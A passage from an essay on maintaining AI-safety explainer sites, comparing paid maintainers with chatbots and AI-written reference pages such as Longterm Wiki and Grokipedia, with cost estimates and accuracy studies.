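This fits the idea that pay leads to better upkeep, but Tidelift had a commercial interest in the result, since it charges companies for well-kept software and pays maintainers to meet its standards. The survey also has the same problem as comparisons of explainer projects, because businesses are more likely to pay for software that is already popular and reliable. Some of the paid maintainers may have followed the practices before anyone paid them, and others may have done so because their contract required it. If the contract was the reason, a funder could learn from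 the survey that the money worked by being tied to particular tasks.

### What pay secures and what it leaves

Pay seems most useful for work that takes many hours at set times, such as writing full-time for three months, producing a new edition every year, or checking application deadlines every fortnight. People with other jobs find it hard to commit to this. Pay probably also helps with thankless tasks, though the newcomers in Gallus's study did more of these when the only reward was a picture of a flower.

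Payment didn't bring AISafety.info many readers. In August 2023, halfway through the second fellowship, Steven Kaas called the site's traffic "pretty low". He expected more traffic after a proper launch, but the launch depended on Rob Miles, and five more fellows wouldn't have changed that.

Paid people burn out too. Andreev had investors' money when he burned out at Arbital, and Sempere suspected burnout when Stafforini, the EA Wiki's grant-funded writer, cut his hours. After the funded 2025 edition of the Shallow review, a co-author told a reader that the team was thinking about updating it continuously and would talk "once we've recovered". A salary can spare someone a second job, but a project with only one paid maintainer still depends on that person.

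Whether pay secures expertise depends on the rate. If AISafety.info's answers have an 18-month half-life, they would need 555 hours of upkeep a year, which would cost about $8,000 at the fellows' rate of $14 an hour and $55,500 at Leech's. The lower rate is enough only if the people who work for it can tell when an argument about alignment has gone out of date. Some fellows probably could, but they would have needed to ask a specialist about questions like the one on neurons.

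## Chatbots and AI-written reference pages as substitutes for maintainers

Software might reduce the work of keeping an explainer site's answers current. A chatbot can write each answer when somebody asks for it, so there is no stored page to go out of date, or a language model can write and revise the stored pages. AISafety.info has tried a chatbot, and Longterm Wiki has tried AI-written pages.

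### How AISafety.info's chatbot works

The team described its method in an AISafety.info post announcing a prototype. Before anyone asks a question, software downloads papers, books and blog posts about alignment, cuts them into pieces of a fixed size, and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Suppose a reader asks whether an AI system on a submarine could resist shutdown, which is too rare a question for anyone to have written up:

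1. The software turns the question into numbers in the same way and finds the pieces of text with the closest numbers.
2. It puts those pieces into a prompt, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
3. A language model writes an answer based on the pieces, with links to the documents they came from.

Programmers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Readers could choose among three difficulty levels, which changed the instructions but not the retrieved text. Human writers still wrote the pop-up definitions of jargon.

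In the prototype, the model always wrote the first answer, and the site then suggested follow-up questions that people had already answered. AISafety.info later described the opposite order, in which readers get a matching human-written answer if the site has one, and the model writes an answer only if it doesn't. This makes sense while the human answers are better, but an outdated page can keep readers from a newer answer. Someone who asked the chatbot about GPT-4 in May 2026 would presumably have got the page that calls it one of OpenAI's latest models.

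### The work that remains

The chatbot answers rare questions, which are too numerous for any team to answer by hand. If 500 visitors a month each asked a question nobody else had asked, and each answer took four hours to write, the work would take 2,000 hours a month.

Somebody still has to choose the texts. The team said it preferred quality to quantity and asked readers to suggest new sources and point out bad ones. A program can fetch new posts from a trusted forum every night, but the old posts stay in the collection, and the search described in the post selects passages by their similarity to the question, not by date. If the collection has six posts about MIRI's work and five of them predate its move into advocacy, the model might get five outdated passages and one current one. It could sort them out if the prompt included the dates, but somebody would have to think to include them.

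The fetching can also stop without readers noticing, as may have happened with the public copy of the collection by August 2024.

Mistakes are harder to correct in a chatbot than on a page. The team admits that the chatbot will sometimes make things up, and suggests checking the linked sources when in doubt. Beginners who need the chatbot are unlikely to be able to do that well. When Thomas Kwa found a gap in a published answer, one edit could fix it for every later reader. A generated answer may have only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer and so may not notice a mistake. If that reader does report one, the team has no page to correct, so it has to change the sources or the prompt and hope that the next answer is better.

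The team also pays for each chatbot answer. If an answer cost two cents, 15,000 monthly visitors asking two questions each would cost $600 a month, a tenth of the skeleton crew's spending. A popular video could multiply that overnight, while extra visitors to a plain web page cost almost nothing.

One commenter asked whether other tools had superseded the chatbot and linked to a similar attempt using NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents. If a general product can do much the same job, the collection of texts is probably worth more than the software built around it.

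### Longterm Wiki's AI-written pages

Longterm Wiki is a reference site on AI risk whose pages are written by language models. Its *About This Wiki* page gives a total of about 550 pages, nearly twice the number of answers on AISafety.info. The site is for funders, researchers and policymakers who want to know where more money or time would do the most good.

Longterm Wiki's *System Architecture* describes how its software makes a page. The software first searches the web with Perplexity, an AI search service, which costs about ten cents. It registers and downloads the sources, and a model writes the page from them. The software then checks quotations against the downloaded text to catch invented ones, fixes faults until the page passes automatic checks, and grades the result.

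A standard page costs $4 to $6, and one with deeper research and a review costs $8 to $12. For the cheapest pages, which cost $2 to $3, the software doesn't download the sources, so it has no text to check the quotations against.

The wiki also records when each page last changed, so its software can send old pages through these steps again on a schedule. If a refresh costs as much as a standard new page, the 139 refreshes a year that AISafety.info would need in the 18-month case would cost at most $834. If a person spent half an hour checking each one at $40 an hour, the total would be about $3,600, compared with $22,000 for doing it all by hand. Some pages would take longer to check, however. A careful check of the answer on power-seeking theorems might take a day, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

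Most of the wiki's automatic checks cover formatting and links, such as whether dollar signs display properly. The grading software scores six qualities, including focus, novelty and rigour. Being up to date isn't one of them, though it might count towards rigour. Contributors aren't allowed to set a page's score by hand, which keeps them from inflating the scores of their own work but also prevents a specialist who spots a serious error from lowering the score.

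### Two versions of the page on AISafety.info

Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info* shows the limits of these checks. The database behind Longterm Wiki dates this version of the page to 2 February 2026. It lists AISafety.info's maintenance as "Active", citing a volunteer team and paid editing fellowships as evidence. Further down, it lists two completed fellowship rounds, with more to follow if the project gets funding. The two rounds with known dates both ended in 2023.

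The page also describes AISafety.info as a registered nonprofit that Rob Miles founded, although the registered charity is its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Its figure of "280+" answers dates from the soft launch in October 2023.

By April 2026, the wiki's page listed the fellowship as paused. An AI-written wiki had therefore improved a page about a small project within about two months, faster than many human editors would have. But the fellowship probably didn't stop between February and April. More likely, a model had written the February version by restating AISafety.info's old announcements in the present tense.

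Comparing quotations with their sources can't catch this kind of mistake, because the old announcements do contain those words. The new date makes information from 2023 look current. A human maintainer could make the same mistake, but might ask someone on the team whether the fellowship was still running.

The software gave the February page 45 out of 100 for quality, on a deliberately harsh scale. That may have been a fair warning, but a reader couldn't have told from the score which claims to doubt.

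### How accurate AI-written encyclopedias are

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 with 885,279 entries. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the articles it examined came largely from Wikipedia and were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. Much of Grokipedia's accuracy therefore depended on Wikipedia's volunteers.

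Adair (2026), the journalist who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the entries about himself for *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600 words and none in Wikipedia's 700. The model seemed to have made up only seven of the 32, so a check for invented details would have missed most of them. Another Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player who had the same name.

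Adair is only one reader and checked only one subject, though he knows it unusually well. He also found faults in the Wikipedia article, which gave too little weight to larger events in his career and included no criticism of his work. He thought AI could help Wikipedia's editors because it is good at finding obscure details.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested accuracy on a much larger scale in *LLMpedia*. They had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. A second model broke articles into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the second model confirmed 68.4 percent of the claims, found 1.2 percent false, and couldn't settle 30.5 percent.

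Many of the unsettled claims may be true, but a maintainer can't tell which without looking them up. If 300 AI-written answers had 20 claims each, at these rates 72 claims would be false and 1,830 would be unsettled. Looking up the unsettled ones at five minutes each would take about 150 hours, as long as checking all 300 answers once by hand at half an hour each.

A stronger model with access to good sources should do better than gpt-5-mini did from memory, but access to sources doesn't guarantee accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics and found LLMpedia more factual, even though Grokipedia's text was much closer to Wikipedia's.

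### When the AI editor stopped

Grokipedia's software was supposed to write articles and keep them current. In August 2026, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson reported in Lawfare that no article appeared to have changed since 24 April. Grokipedia had six million articles by then, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*.

Grokipedia's automated editors, which made most of the changes, stopped in stages between March and mid-April, ThePrint reported, and then the queue of readers' suggestions froze too. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* adds that the system had been accepting 76.5 percent of factual corrections before the stop. One stuck suggestion, which several people had submitted with plenty of sources, was that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had begun selling shares to the public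 on 12 June. Updates resumed in late September, after about five months.

An AI editor won't burn out or leave for a research post, but somebody has to keep it running, pay for it and notice when it stops. A site with one programmer and a nightly script still depends on that one person. If the script fails after the programmer has moved on, nobody may notice until a reader complains.

ThePrint reported that Grokipedia's edit log also listed some edits as rejected even though their text seemed to be in the live articles. Such a log may be the only way for outsiders to tell whether an AI-maintained site is being kept up.

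### Whether general assistants make explainers unnecessary

A newcomer can ask ChatGPT or Claude why an AI system might resist shutdown, get an answer at the right level, and ask about any word they don't understand. In 2023, one of AISafety.info's first critics wanted to know what "increasingly capable" AI systems were capable of. A general assistant would now answer that question in seconds, so it's reasonable to ask whether anyone still needs a site with 300 fixed answers.

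Programmers have largely stopped asking one another for help on the public website Stack Overflow. In early 2014, people posted more than 200,000 questions there a month. In December 2025 they posted 3,862, 78 percent fewer than a year earlier (Techzine, *Stack Overflow in freefall*), and in July 2026 they posted 1,442 (PPC Land, *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*). AI can't explain the whole decline, because the number of questions peaked long before generative AI (Poleg, *Questions Humans Still Ask*).

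*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compares Stack Overflow questions from before and after ChatGPT's release. Easy questions declined almost exclusively on topics where the site already had plenty of material, while difficult questions became a larger share. That's bad news for explainer projects, since "What is instrumental convergence?" is an easy question on a subject with plenty of existing text. An assistant can probably replace a site's most basic pages first.

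Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share of its readers. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen about 8 percent in a year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Killing Wikipedia’s Human Traffic*. He blamed generative AI, social media, and especially search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. The foundation noticed the drop only after improving its method for separating people from bots. Wikipedia had more than 88 billion nonhuman views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center.

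There is better evidence that AI caused part of the decline. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's launch, editing and viewing fell more for the similar articles, at least among those that were newly created and popular.

Projects that lose readers can also lose future maintainers. According to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), people usually become Wikipedia editors by reading an article, noticing an error or gap, and clicking the edit button. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that new registrations across its projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and he calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire." The foundation has also warned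 that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

Defenders of reference sites reply that assistants depend on pages that somebody has to keep correct. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, the researcher Sharma notes that AI models learned from sites like Stack Overflow and are now "thinning the source that created them." *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests, less gloomily, that the same reasoning has moved to private chats and company wikis. But an explanation in a private chat doesn't help the next person with the same question.

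Assistants also spread bad pages, so someone who has never visited Grokipedia can still pick up its mistakes. Hardwareluxx's *Studien zeigen*, reporting on an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, describes an analysis that found mentions of Grokipedia in hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT answers.

The reply is stronger for Wikipedia than for AISafety.info, which mostly explains papers and forum posts that an assistant can read directly. Omohundro's paper, for example, would still be online if the site vanished. An explainer adds a judgement about which arguments have survived criticism and which of them a beginner needs. If assistants can make that judgement equally well from the originals, the case for maintaining 300 separate answers is fairly weak. Otherwise, a good page might improve thousands of chatbot conversations even if it gains no visitors.

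Another possible reason to keep such a site is its independence from AI companies. An OpenAI assistant might give a fair answer about whether OpenAI takes extinction risk seriously, but a reader has good reason to want a second source. AISafety.info would offer a second opinion, though not a neutral one, because it has strong views of its own.

Researchers could test much of this with a small study. They could take 50 questions that visitors have typed into AISafety.info's search box, collect answers from the site and from two or three assistants, and ask specialists to grade them without knowing which source each answer came from. Beginners could then say which answers they understood. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

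### AI systems as editors

An editor also has to judge whether an objection is serious and whether a page is worth an expert's time. The closest test of this kind of judgment in AI safety used research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers score AI-written proposals, then asked models which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

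With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models scored close enough to 50 percent that they could have been guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they talked in pairs and the organisers kept only strongly held judgements. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

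Judging a proposal means predicting whether research will work, while checking an explainer mostly means comparing it with what researchers have already written. Models may be much better at checking explainers, which TASTE didn't test. But some editorial decisions are more like judging a proposal. Whether AISafety.info should give a new objection one sentence or a whole page depends partly on how important the objection will turn out to be.

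A site could use a model to find possible problems and leave those decisions to people. Every month, the model could read all 300 answers along with recent news and research, and list sentences that look outdated. It might easily have flagged that one page described MIRI's move into governance while the page on governance groups left MIRI out.

Suppose the model flags 40 sentences a month, ten of them real problems, and a maintainer needs 15 minutes to assess each flag. Assessing them all takes 120 hours a year, only a little less than the 150 hours needed to check every answer once by hand. But if the model misses few problems, the maintainer learns about an outdated answer within a month instead of up to a year later. Fixing the answers takes as long as before unless the model also drafts the fixes, and those drafts need human review.
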